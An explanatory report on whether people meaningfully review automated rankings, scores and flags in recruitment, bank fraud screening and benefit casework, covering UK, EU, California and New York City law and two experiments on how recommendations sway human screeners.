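# Human review of automated candidate ranking and case prioritisation: who is accountable when the system only suggests

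## How rankings and flags decide what people look at

Decision-support software scores, ranks or flags people, payments and cases so that staff can decide what to do about them. Employers use it to sort job applications, banks to pick out suspicious payments, and public agencies to prioritise claims and messages. These organisations commonly say that the software only suggests and a person makes each decision. Whether that person can fairly be held accountable for the result depends on what they did, and their options depend on what the software shows them.

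In this report, a *suggestion* is any score, rank, flag or recommended action meant to inform a person's decision. The *reviewer*, such as a recruiter, fraud analyst or caseworker, receives the suggestion and, at least on paper, decides. The *deploying organisation* is the employer, bank or agency that uses the system on people, and the *vendor* is the company that builds or supplies it.

Most suggestions start as a *score*, a numerical estimate of something the organisation cares about, such as fit for a job, chance of fraud or urgency. A *rank* is an item's position after the software sorts all the items by score. Unlike a score, a rank depends on the other items, so the same application might come 40th in a quiet month and 400th in a busy one. A *flag* is a yes-or-no mark, usually set by comparing a score with a *cut-off*. A cut-off is the score or rank at which an item's treatment changes.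 Somebody may enter it into the software, or it may be wherever reviewers stop reading. Some systems have two cut-offs with a *review band* between them. Items inside the band go to a person, and the system handles the rest automatically.

### A ranked list of job applicants

*Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a typical hiring sequence. The applicant submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system looks for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters the application. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. An application that scores below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter sees it.

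According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers feed in behaviour games, psychometric tests and interview transcripts as well as CVs, and some tools evaluate the language, tone and content of a candidate's speech on video to predict personality type. The output is often a "fit" score, which the software computes using weights the recruiter chooses for traits that suit the role, such as being adaptable or resourceful. Employers told the ICO that hiring managers then review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand who goes forward, according to its *Meaningful human involvement*.

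Before ranking applicants, some employers ask yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether they have the right to work in the UK. These apply a fixed rule that anyone can state and check, and the ICO does not count their outcome as a decision. A fit score involves an evaluation of the applicant, so it matters more who reviews it and how.

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants and 10 hours of recruiter time. The software ranks all 1,000 and removes none. The recruiter starts at the top and spends 3 minutes on each application, so the time runs out after number 200. The employer picks its interviewees from those 200 and rejects the other 800 applicants, whose applications nobody has read. The software has no threshold set, and the recruiter could open any application on the list, but rank 200 still has the same effect as a preset cut-off.

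Staffing alone sets the cut-off at 200. If the recruiter had 20 hours, it would move to 400. Reading every application would take 50 hours, and spreading the original 10 hours across all of them would leave 36 seconds each. Real intakes can be far larger. The ICO describes one company that gets around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles in its annual recruitment drive. At 3 minutes each, reading them would take one person 500 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work.

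A recruiter with time to read 200 of 1,000 applications would leave 800 unread even without software, perhaps by reading the first 200 to arrive, so it would be unfair to blame the ranking for that number. But the ranking does determine which 800 go unread. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants would do the job very well. A random 200 would include about 10 of them, while a decent ranking might bring 30 into the top 200. The employer is much better off, but 20 excellent applicants are still rejected without any person considering them. The employer won't find out, because nobody reads their applications. A ranking that undervalues applicants with career breaks, for example, will also leave the same people unread every time they apply, whereas luck changes from one vacancy to the next.

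### A payment flagged for an analyst

A bank's fraud system typically scores a payment before the money moves, based on the amount, payee, time and device, and how these compare with the customer's habits. A hypothetical bank might score 100,000 payments a day on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The system lets payments below 700 through, blocks those above 950, and sends the 200 or so in between to an analyst. The analyst sees the score, the account history and perhaps a reason or two (new payee, unusual hour), then releases or stops the payment. At 10 minutes each, these reviews take about 33 hours, a full day's work for five analysts.

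At this bank, a person makes the decision on 200 of every 100,000 payments. A fraudster who has studied a customer's habits might send £900 to a plausible builder's account on a weekday afternoon. If the payment scores 640, it goes through in seconds. No analyst has approved or overlooked it, because none saw it, and the bank finds out only if the customer notices. If the system blocks a genuine house deposit that scored 960, no analyst sees that either, but the customer will probably call within the hour.

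Public agencies use similar systems. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) administers Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, and pays repayable advances to new claimants. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that suspected fraud in these advances had reached 100,000 claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The department responded with several controls, including a model that scores each request before payment. The requests with the highest risk scores go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. A lower score does not trigger this review, even if the score is wrong.

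### A caseworker's priority queue

Universal Credit claimants also write to the department through an online journal. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a public transparency record, describes a tool that flags messages that may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer urgent ones sooner. The tool analyses the wording of each message and covers two million messages a month, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). Caseworkers see flags on some messages in their inbox, while the unflagged messages stay in place, waiting for a reply.

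A queue like this can look harmless because no one is refused anything. A similar tool scans about 25,000 documents a day in benefit customers' post and sends those from "potentially" vulnerable people to a queue for a report. Its public record, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, lists "N/A" under appeals and review, on the ground that the output does not affect the award or size of any benefit payment. That may well be right about the money, but it doesn't account for how long people wait.

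Suppose a team receives 110 messages a day, can answer 100, and works down from the highest priority. On Monday 10 go unanswered. On Tuesday those 10 are ranked with 110 new messages, and most go unanswered again because they have the lowest scores. After 20 working days 200 messages are waiting. One is from a claimant who mentions, in flat administrative language, that the landlord has changed the locks. The message contains no wording that the software associates with danger, so an urgent case sits near the bottom without any caseworker having decided that it could wait. A rule that raises a message's priority as it ages would eventually bring it to the top, but possibly after the claimant has spent two weeks without a home.

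The order in which a system ranks people or cases can therefore be a decision in itself. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients into urgency categories, and treats this triage as an automated decision about the patient if no person is meaningfully involved. Inspections work similarly. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes a risk rating that helps the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency prioritise visits to garages that carry out MOT tests, Britain's regular roadworthiness checks. The inspector judges what is wrong at a garage, but the rating has already influenced which garages inspectors visit.

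### What the reviewer sees, when, and with what expectation

A suggestion can affect which items a person sees, the order in which they see them, and what they expect to find when they open one. The 800 unread applicants and the £900 payment are examples of the first effect, and the claimant with the changed locks is an example of the second. In all three examples, the harm was done before the reviewer used any judgement, so a more careful reviewer would not have prevented it. More reviewing hours, a different cut-off, or a check of a few random items from the unread part of the list would have helped. The deploying organisation usually makes those choices.

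Scores and rankings also create expectations that affect how reviewers read the items they open. An analyst who opens a payment with a score of 940 is looking for fraud, and a recruiter who opens the third-ranked CV is looking for a reason to say yes. The recruiter might read the same CV less favourably if it were ranked 190th. One employer in the ICO's case studies shows its recruiting manager a red, amber or green score for each candidate alongside the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them.

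*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence. A reviewer who checks the evidence and then agrees with the software is not showing automation bias, even if the software turns out to be wrong. Automation bias also does not explain what happened to the 800 applicants, because no reviewer considered them. Training staff to resist it therefore addresses only the third of the three effects.

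An *override* is a reviewer's decision that departs from the suggestion. The *agreement rate* is the share of reviewed items on which the final decision matches the suggestion. If the invented employer's software also marks each application "progress" or "reject", and the recruiter departs from the mark on 10 of the 200 applications reviewed, there are 10 overrides and the agreement rate is 95%. That figure alone doesn't distinguish good software from an inattentive recruiter. It also covers only the 200 reviewed applications. If the software marked all the unread applications "reject", 990 of the 1,000 outcomes (99%) match its marks, but nobody reviewed 800 of those 990.

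### How widely organisations use these tools

Official statistics count fully automated decisions better than they count suggestions. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), 5% of businesses that used AI, and 8% of large ones, said they had automated decision-making tools, defined as tools that decide "automatically without human involvement". Under that definition, the invented employer could honestly answer no. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment, notes that many organisations class their systems as "decision support", which keeps the reported level of automation low. It also reports that the UK government's register of algorithmic tools listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, including tools for detecting welfare fraud and prioritising tax investigations.

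Better figures are available for finance, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey of AI on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 responding firms, 86% reported using AI of some kind, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The figure was 75% in 2024, although the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions have changed since. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents (software that carries out tasks in several steps), mostly to support decisions that people make. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). By the firms' own account, then, their agents normally make suggestions and people decide.

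Employers' own accounts of who makes hiring decisions have turned out to be unreliable. The ICO's *Introduction* to its recruitment findings explains that during 2025 the regulator contacted 37 employers it thought likely to be using automated recruitment tools. Most of those it spoke to thought the rules on automated decisions probably didn't apply to them. After looking at how they worked, the regulator concluded that 16 were probably letting the software decide. Because the regulator had chosen likely users of these tools, 16 in 37 is not a rate for employers in general, but the finding is reason enough not to rely on what an employer says about who decides.

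## Testing whether a person really makes the decision

An employer can truthfully say that its managers make the hiring decisions but be unable to name a manager who decided on a particular applicant. A general description of the process is therefore weak evidence that a person really makes each decision. A better test is to pick one affected person and work backwards from what happened to them.

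### Following one person's outcome

1. Name the outcome as the person experienced it, such as "the employer turned me down" or "the bank froze my account from Friday night until Tuesday". A score of 412 is not an outcome.
2. Find the moment when the outcome became fixed. This is the last point at which anyone could have changed it before it took effect.
3. Identify who could have changed it at that moment, by name if possible.
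4. Ask what information that person had, whether they had the authority to choose differently, and whether they considered the case at all.

Of the 1,000 applicants to the invented employer, one was ranked 150 and another 640. The recruiter read the first applicant's application for three minutes and could have put it forward or turned it down whatever its rank, so if the employer rejected that applicant, the recruiter made the decision. The applicant ranked 640 was ruled out when the employer chose its interviewees from the first 200. The recruiter had the authority to open that application but had no time left and knew only the applicant's rank, so the software's ranking was the only assessment of that person.

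In step 2, it is easy to pick a moment that is too late or too early. If a manager selects 800 names and clicks "reject", a person has performed the last action, but the ranking had already determined which names to select. Earlier, the people who chose the software's weights influenced every application without considering any of them. If a rejected applicant complains and a manager then reads the application properly, the manager has made a second decision, but the software still made the first.

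### The UK test

UK law applies a similar test. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the reform as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The safeguards apply only to "significant" decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect on the person, for example on their job prospects or access to money.

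The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), sets out five criteria for *meaningful human involvement*. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand how the system works, what it produces and where it can go wrong;
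- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

An organisation can document the reviewer's powers and training with a job description and a course certificate. The first and last criteria concern what the reviewer did with a particular case, so the evidence for them has to come from that case.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks don't meet that standard. If a manager examines 50 of 1,000 automated rejections, the sample is useful because it may reveal a fault in the software, but the other 950 applicants have still been rejected without human involvement.

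The review also has to come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits in real time and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats these decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement. It takes the same view of systems in which people only design the software or enter the data.

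Organisations should also record how the person took part. The draft prescribes no format, but a record that answers step 4 above would show who opened the case, when, what they could see and why they made their decision. The ICO also warns that profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour, can produce complex profiles that reviewers find hard to explain or challenge. Fit scores are profiles, so a recruiter who sees only the score has little basis for questioning it.

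This guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the regulator had indicated that the final version would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, has since given a date of "Winter 2026". On 13 November the regulator, by then renamed the Information Commission but still commonly called the ICO, described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). Mondaq reports that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. Article 22A binds organisations in the meantime, and the final guidance could change only how the regulator interprets it.

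### One recruiter, two kinds of decision

The ICO tested these ideas on real employers in its recruitment study. The clearest case was a manager who used red, amber and green scores for candidates and only glanced at the reds. The ICO concluded that the manager had "rubber-stamped" those rejections, which made them solely automated. When the manager weighed up a green candidate's answers, the decision was human. Decisions on amber candidates could be either, depending on whether the manager reviewed the candidate.

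So an employer can't give one answer for its whole process when asked whether a person really makes the decision. Binns and Veale (2021) point out in *Is That Your Final Decision?* that a process with generally adequate human input can still automate decisions for some people. In hiring, these are largely the candidates the software scored badly, who are the least likely to get a second opinion even though they have the most reason to want one.

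The ICO reports that it frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates, but it gives no rate. It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells to recruiters, so its figure is a rough guide at best, but it is hard to reconcile with the usual assurance that a person makes each decision. According to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the 16 organisations the regulator wrote to after the study have committed to acting on its recommendations.

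The ICO says employers can either arrange meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate, including the low scorers, or let the software decide and apply the safeguards in Article 22C. In its example of meaningful involvement, a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and interview responses, has the CVs to hand, and decides on each candidate. Under the Article 22C safeguards, employers must give candidates information about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

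For the invented employer, reading the other 800 applications at 3 minutes each would take 40 more hours. Under the second option, if 80 of the 800 rejected applicants asked for a human review, the reading would take 4 hours. The employer would also have to explain its decisions, and a general privacy notice would not be enough. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the draft calls for information about the actual outcome and the parts of the person's case that influenced it. Even with this extra work, the second option could easily cost less.

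This approach depends on candidates knowing that software rejected them and bothering to object. It is also harder to use if the decision relies on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity, for which UK law sets stricter conditions. But it is lawful and at least transparent. The employers in the study mostly claimed human review instead, and so didn't think they owed anyone the safeguards, even though nobody was reviewing the people at the bottom of the list.

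### The EU test: how much the score matters

The EU has kept the older and stricter rule. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision is allowed only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or EU or national law authorises it, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. An organisation therefore gains more in the EU than in the UK by calling a process "decision support", because doing so can take the process outside a prohibition.

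The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, limited that escape route in December 2023. Its judgment in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) was the first to address the scope of Article 22, according to Research for Change's *Hidden Risks of Automated Decision-Making*. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for someone whom a lender then refused a loan. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

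The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants would fall into a gap in the law, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The SCHUFA test differs from the UK's. Suppose a loan officer spends 20 minutes on every file and still refuses 97% of low scorers, because most of them can't afford the loan. The officer makes the decisions under the ICO's criteria. Under SCHUFA, the score might still count as an automated decision by the credit agency, since the lender almost always follows it. The Court did not say how strong the reliance has to be, or whether careful review by the lender makes a difference. The German court that referred the case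 had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so it is unclear how the judgment applies to a lender that departs from scores a quarter of the time. UK courts may take SCHUFA into account but don't have to follow it, and Parliament has since replaced the article that the Court interpreted.

### Uber's two reviewers

Two Amsterdam courts disagreed about the same human review. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. It explained that its software flagged suspicious behaviour, a specialised team investigated, and two employees had to agree before the company deactivated anyone. The first court accepted this explanation as showing "meaningful human intervention", according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

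On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber's protocols required the team to analyse facts beyond the software's output. But Uber didn't explain to the court how its employees had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. It found that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court accepted that a person had probably intervened in that case.

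Requiring two trained reviewers to agree is, on paper, a stronger arrangement than having one manager glance at a dashboard, but the appeal court wanted to know what the reviewers had done about each driver. An interview was good evidence of that, though not conclusive, since a reviewer can make up their mind before holding it. A reviewer can also examine trip records closely without phoning anyone, but the organisation then needs some other way to prove that the review happened.

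In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority gave Uber a much larger fine of €824,990,000 for automatic account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, gives the ground as a "complete absence of human intervention". The decision therefore gives little guidance on how much review is enough. The authority did treat temporary suspensions as significant decisions, because a driver with a blocked account can't earn. Uber has appealed and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

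Classing a decision as human-made also affects what the individual concerned can find out about it. The Court of Appeal limited one of the GDPR's rights to an explanation to solely automated decisions, so even modest human involvement can remove that right. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticises this reading because an algorithm may play a crucial part even when a person takes the final decision, and the individual concerned still has an interest in knowing how the algorithm worked.

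### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk according to its intended purpose, regardless of who makes the final decision. Annex III lists the high-risk purposes, which include evaluating job candidates. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the Commission confirms in draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026 that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, concludes that a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

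Article 6(3) provides a way out. A system with a listed purpose can avoid the high-risk label if it does one of four limited things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
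- performs a task that is preparatory to one of the assessments in Annex III.

Translating CVs or indexing them for search is a much better example of preparation than ranking candidates, though a vendor might describe ranking that way because the recruiter still has to assess the candidates. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the draft guidelines, all four conditions are to be read narrowly. A system with an Annex III purpose is also always high-risk if it profiles people, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. A fit score is profiling because it evaluates a person's likely performance at work from their personal data, so the exemption isn't available, however carefully the recruiter reads the list.

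Providers can still misapply the exemption, because they assess their own products. Freshfields, another law firm, describes it as a right to "self-declare" that a system is not high-risk. An employer buying a tool declared this way should ask which of the four conditions the vendor relies on, and whether the tool scores or sorts people. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*.

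### California and New York City

The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology apply to businesses that use a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A covered business must notify people before using the tool, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

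These three conditions resemble the ICO's criteria and require analysis as well as authority, but they are less explicit about timing and records. An earlier draft of the California rules differed more, because it also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by supplying a score that the person uses as a key factor. The regulator dropped that part in 2025. Using fit scores to help judge the 200 applications the recruiter read could have brought the employer within the rules under the earlier draft, but it doesn't under the final version, as long as the recruiter's analysis is real.

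New York City's Local Law 144 applies only to employment. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, but the city's rules narrow that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including one reached by a person.

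Suppose an employer gives a fit score 30% of the weight in its final choice, and the CV and the interview 35% each, but interviews only the 50 candidates with the highest scores. The score alone then decides who gets an interview. An employer that examines only the final stage will miss this, and may conclude that the law doesn't apply because the score carries the least weight.

The city has enforced the law since July 2023, but outsiders have found little sign of compliance. Student investigators working with Wright and colleagues (2024) on *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer can decide for itself that its tool falls outside the law's definition without telling anyone. In December 2025 an audit by the New York State Comptroller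 criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, and the auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same companies.

In both places, employers make the first judgement about whether they are covered, and the description "a person decides" helps to exclude them. The employers the ICO looked at also concluded that they weren't covered, even under a broader test, so a better definition won't fix this alone, and somebody also has to check what happens to people with low scores.

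### Three cases under each test

These laws apply in different places and to different organisations, but the table applies each of them to the same facts. In the frozen account case, a variation on the invented bank, the bank's system freezes an account on Friday night and an analyst first looks at it on Tuesday.

| Test | 800 unread applicants | Account frozen before review | Case left at the bottom of a queue |
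|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Article 22A | Probably solely automated | Initial freeze probably automated; the decision to keep or lift it can be human | Unsettled |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Probably solely automated | Probably automated; the Uber fine points this way but is under appeal | Unsettled |
| EU, AI Act | High-risk, whoever decides | Fraud detection is excluded from the high-risk credit category | Probably not high-risk if the tool only orders messages about benefits |
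| California | Probably covered | Mostly outside, because much of the customer data held by banks is exempt | Outside, because the rules cover businesses and not public agencies |
| New York City | Covered if rank alone decides who goes unread | Outside | Outside |

The employer in the case of the 800 applicants has one reasonable argument, which is that the software rejected nobody and a person decided to stop at number 200. The ICO doesn't count the result of a fixed rule as a decision, as with "kill questions". But a rule to read the top 200 by fit score depends on the software's evaluation of every applicant, whereas a rule to read the first 200 applications to arrive would involve no evaluation. The ICO's finding about the red candidates also supports calling these decisions automated, and the case is stronger here because nobody even glanced at the applicants below number 200. The answer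 is less certain in California, where an employer might argue that the recruiter's work on the top 200 amounts to involvement in the whole selection. That reading would defeat much of the purpose of the definition, since reviewing the favourites would excuse ignoring everyone else.

Freezing the account and continuing the freeze are separate decisions. The customer loses access to their money on Friday night, and no analyst could have prevented that. On Tuesday, an analyst with the account history and the power to unfreeze the account can properly decide whether the freeze continues. The ICO says that freezing an account over possible fraud can be a significant decision, and under its timing rule Tuesday's review comes too late to make Friday's freeze a human decision. The bank may have a good reason to freeze first and review later, since stolen money can be gone within minutes. It would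 do better to admit that the software imposes the freeze, tell the customer how to challenge it and have an analyst on duty at weekends. In the EU, it would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, whose recitals mention fraud monitoring as something that national law may authorise.

The claimant whose landlord changed the locks is the hardest case because step 2 of the procedure has no obvious answer. Nobody refuses the claimant anything, and the team could open the message on any day. One workable choice is the last day on which a reply would have helped. If a friend could offer the claimant a sofa until Friday, the outcome became fixed when the team stopped work on Friday. Caseworkers had the authority to open the message all week, but no information that would have led them to it.

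It is unclear whether a position in a queue legally counts as a "decision", and as a significant one. The ICO's guidance supports the view that it does, because it defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion that may influence actions, and includes access to housing and essential public services in its list of serious effects. On the other hand, the queue doesn't change the claimant's entitlement, and most people near the bottom lose only time. Binns and Veale ask whether significance should depend on the effects a process could have or only on those it does have for a given person. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently separate the people who will suffer serious effects from those who won't. The department's tool can't do this reliably, since it placed this message at the bottom.

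A Dutch case may eventually help clarify whether ranking people counts as making a decision about them. WIE International, a foundation bringing a collective claim against Uber, argues that the company's automated allocation of rides is a prohibited decision because it determines which rides and earnings each driver can get. Ride allocation resembles a queue because it refuses nobody outright but affects people by putting some ahead of others. If the court accepts the argument, agencies in the EU will find it harder to treat the order of their cases as mere administration. However, a driver's lost fares are easier to prove than the harm from a late reply, so a win for the drivers wouldn't settle the legal position of someone waiting for a caseworker.

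## What recruiters do with candidate recommendations

In the ICO's recruitment study, managers often gave low-scoring candidates no real consideration. An employer could require recruiters to read every application, with the software's recommendation beside it. Whether that protects candidates from a biased ranking depends on what recruiters do with the recommendation, which researchers have tested in experiments and on real vacancies.

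### The University of Washington experiment

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people in the United States to screen candidates for jobs ranging from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all about equally qualified. The fifth had a résumé written for a different job.

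The researchers generated the work histories with ChatGPT, had other people rate them, and kept the four with the closest ratings for each job. Names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student association, indicated each candidate's race.

Everyone did four rounds, the first without recommendations. In the other three, in random order, they saw recommendations with no racial bias, moderate bias or severe bias. The researchers simulated these recommendations to control the bias. Recommendations with no bias included one candidate of each race, and those with severe bias included both candidates of one race and neither of the other. For moderate bias, the researchers had three real language models rank the résumés, found that they favoured white candidates about three-quarters of the time, and copied that rate. Some participants saw a reversed version that favoured non-white candidates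 just as often.

The analysis covers 1,526 rounds. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant picked both white candidates and only one of the other two. High-status jobs paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and low-status jobs $30,000 to $35,000.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
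| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Non-white candidates only | 9% | 14% |

Without recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were moderately biased, the researchers found no significant difference between people's choices and the recommendations. People deviated slightly from the recommendations only when the bias was severe. The study's best-known result, that people favoured the recommended group up to 90% of the time, comes from the rounds with severe bias for high-status jobs.

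Doubting the software gave participants limited protection from its bias. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the software recommended only non-white ones. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 points when a severe bias matched common American stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. They may have noticed the bias only when it was familiar.

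Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates. This test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories, in this case race and social status, to estimate associations they may not be aware of. The University of Washington reported that bias "dropped 13%" among people who took the test first, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs rose by about 13 points, while preference for Asian candidates for low-status jobs fell by a similar amount. The order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. People's test scores also didn't predict their choices. An employer could reasonably try the test, but shouldn't count on it to cut bias by 13%.

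### What the 90% does not show

A participant in a severe round had to pick three people, but the software recommended only two, so anyone who followed it completely still had one place to fill. Someone who ignored it and picked three of the four qualified candidates at random would have included both recommended candidates half the time. The recommendations therefore raised that rate from about 50% to 90%. This is a large effect, but it doesn't mean that people would have followed the software whatever it recommended.

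Participants also had little to lose by following the recommendation. The four main candidates were about equally good, so a participant with no strong view could sensibly use it to break the tie. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so we can't know from this experiment how many people would have followed a recommendation to choose a clearly worse candidate.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Many had a little experience of hiring or managing, but the researchers didn't select them for being recruiters. They received $8.65 whatever they chose, and would never have to work with the person they picked or explain the choice to a rejected candidate. A recruiter with more at stake might take more care, though one on the 150th application of the week might take less.

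Participants picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 rounds, or 15%. The researchers treated this as a sign of inattention and left those rounds out. That makes sense if the aim is to measure the effect of recommendations on people who read the résumés, but real recruiters are sometimes inattentive too. (The researchers dropped another 429 rounds because of an error in how often the software recommended each group.)

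Near-ties are common in real recruitment. The invented employer has about 30 excellent applicants among the 200 its recruiter reads. If it can interview only 15 of the 30, the recruiter has to choose between people who are about equally good. A biased ranking could sway many of those choices in the same direction, and the employer might see no drop in the quality of its hires. The excellent applicants who missed out would still have lost a fair chance at the job.

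### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, recruited 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The HR professionals chose whom to hire, and the bankers chose whom to lend to.

The applicants were drawn from 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up sets of numbers and played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple and decided how much to repay. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of system to predict who would do well. A "generic" system used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans. A "fair" system left out gender and nationality.

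The professionals first said which characteristics they preferred in an applicant, then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Of these professionals, 460 received no advice, 474 received advice from the fair system and 477 received advice from the generic one. The advice gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic. Participants knew which kind of system they had, and those with the generic one had read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Part of the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

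Even when the system graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, and rated both systems as equally fair.

Participants who said they had relied on the system were no more likely to follow its recommendations than those who said they hadn't. An employer that asks its recruiters how much weight they give a score should therefore treat the answers with caution.

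Weak advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals without advice tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared with the fair system. With the generic system it became a bias against women, most clearly among male participants. The generic system also made people less likely to choose Italian applicants, and the fair system didn't remove German participants' bias against Italians. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either system as without one.

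*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the researchers' conference paper on the experiment, concludes that the experiment showed "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject automated advice even when it would help, rather than automation bias. It also concludes that human oversight failed to prevent discrimination. Both conclusions can be true, because people who ignore most of a system's advice can still let through some of its bias if they don't ignore the bad advice more often than the good.

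### Why one group followed the advice and the other mostly didn't

The results are roughly comparable because chance would have produced a figure of about 50% in both experiments. Recommendations raised the figure from 50% to 90% among the Washington participants, but only to 55% among the European professionals. The tasks differed in too many other ways for us to conclude that only professionals resist advice.

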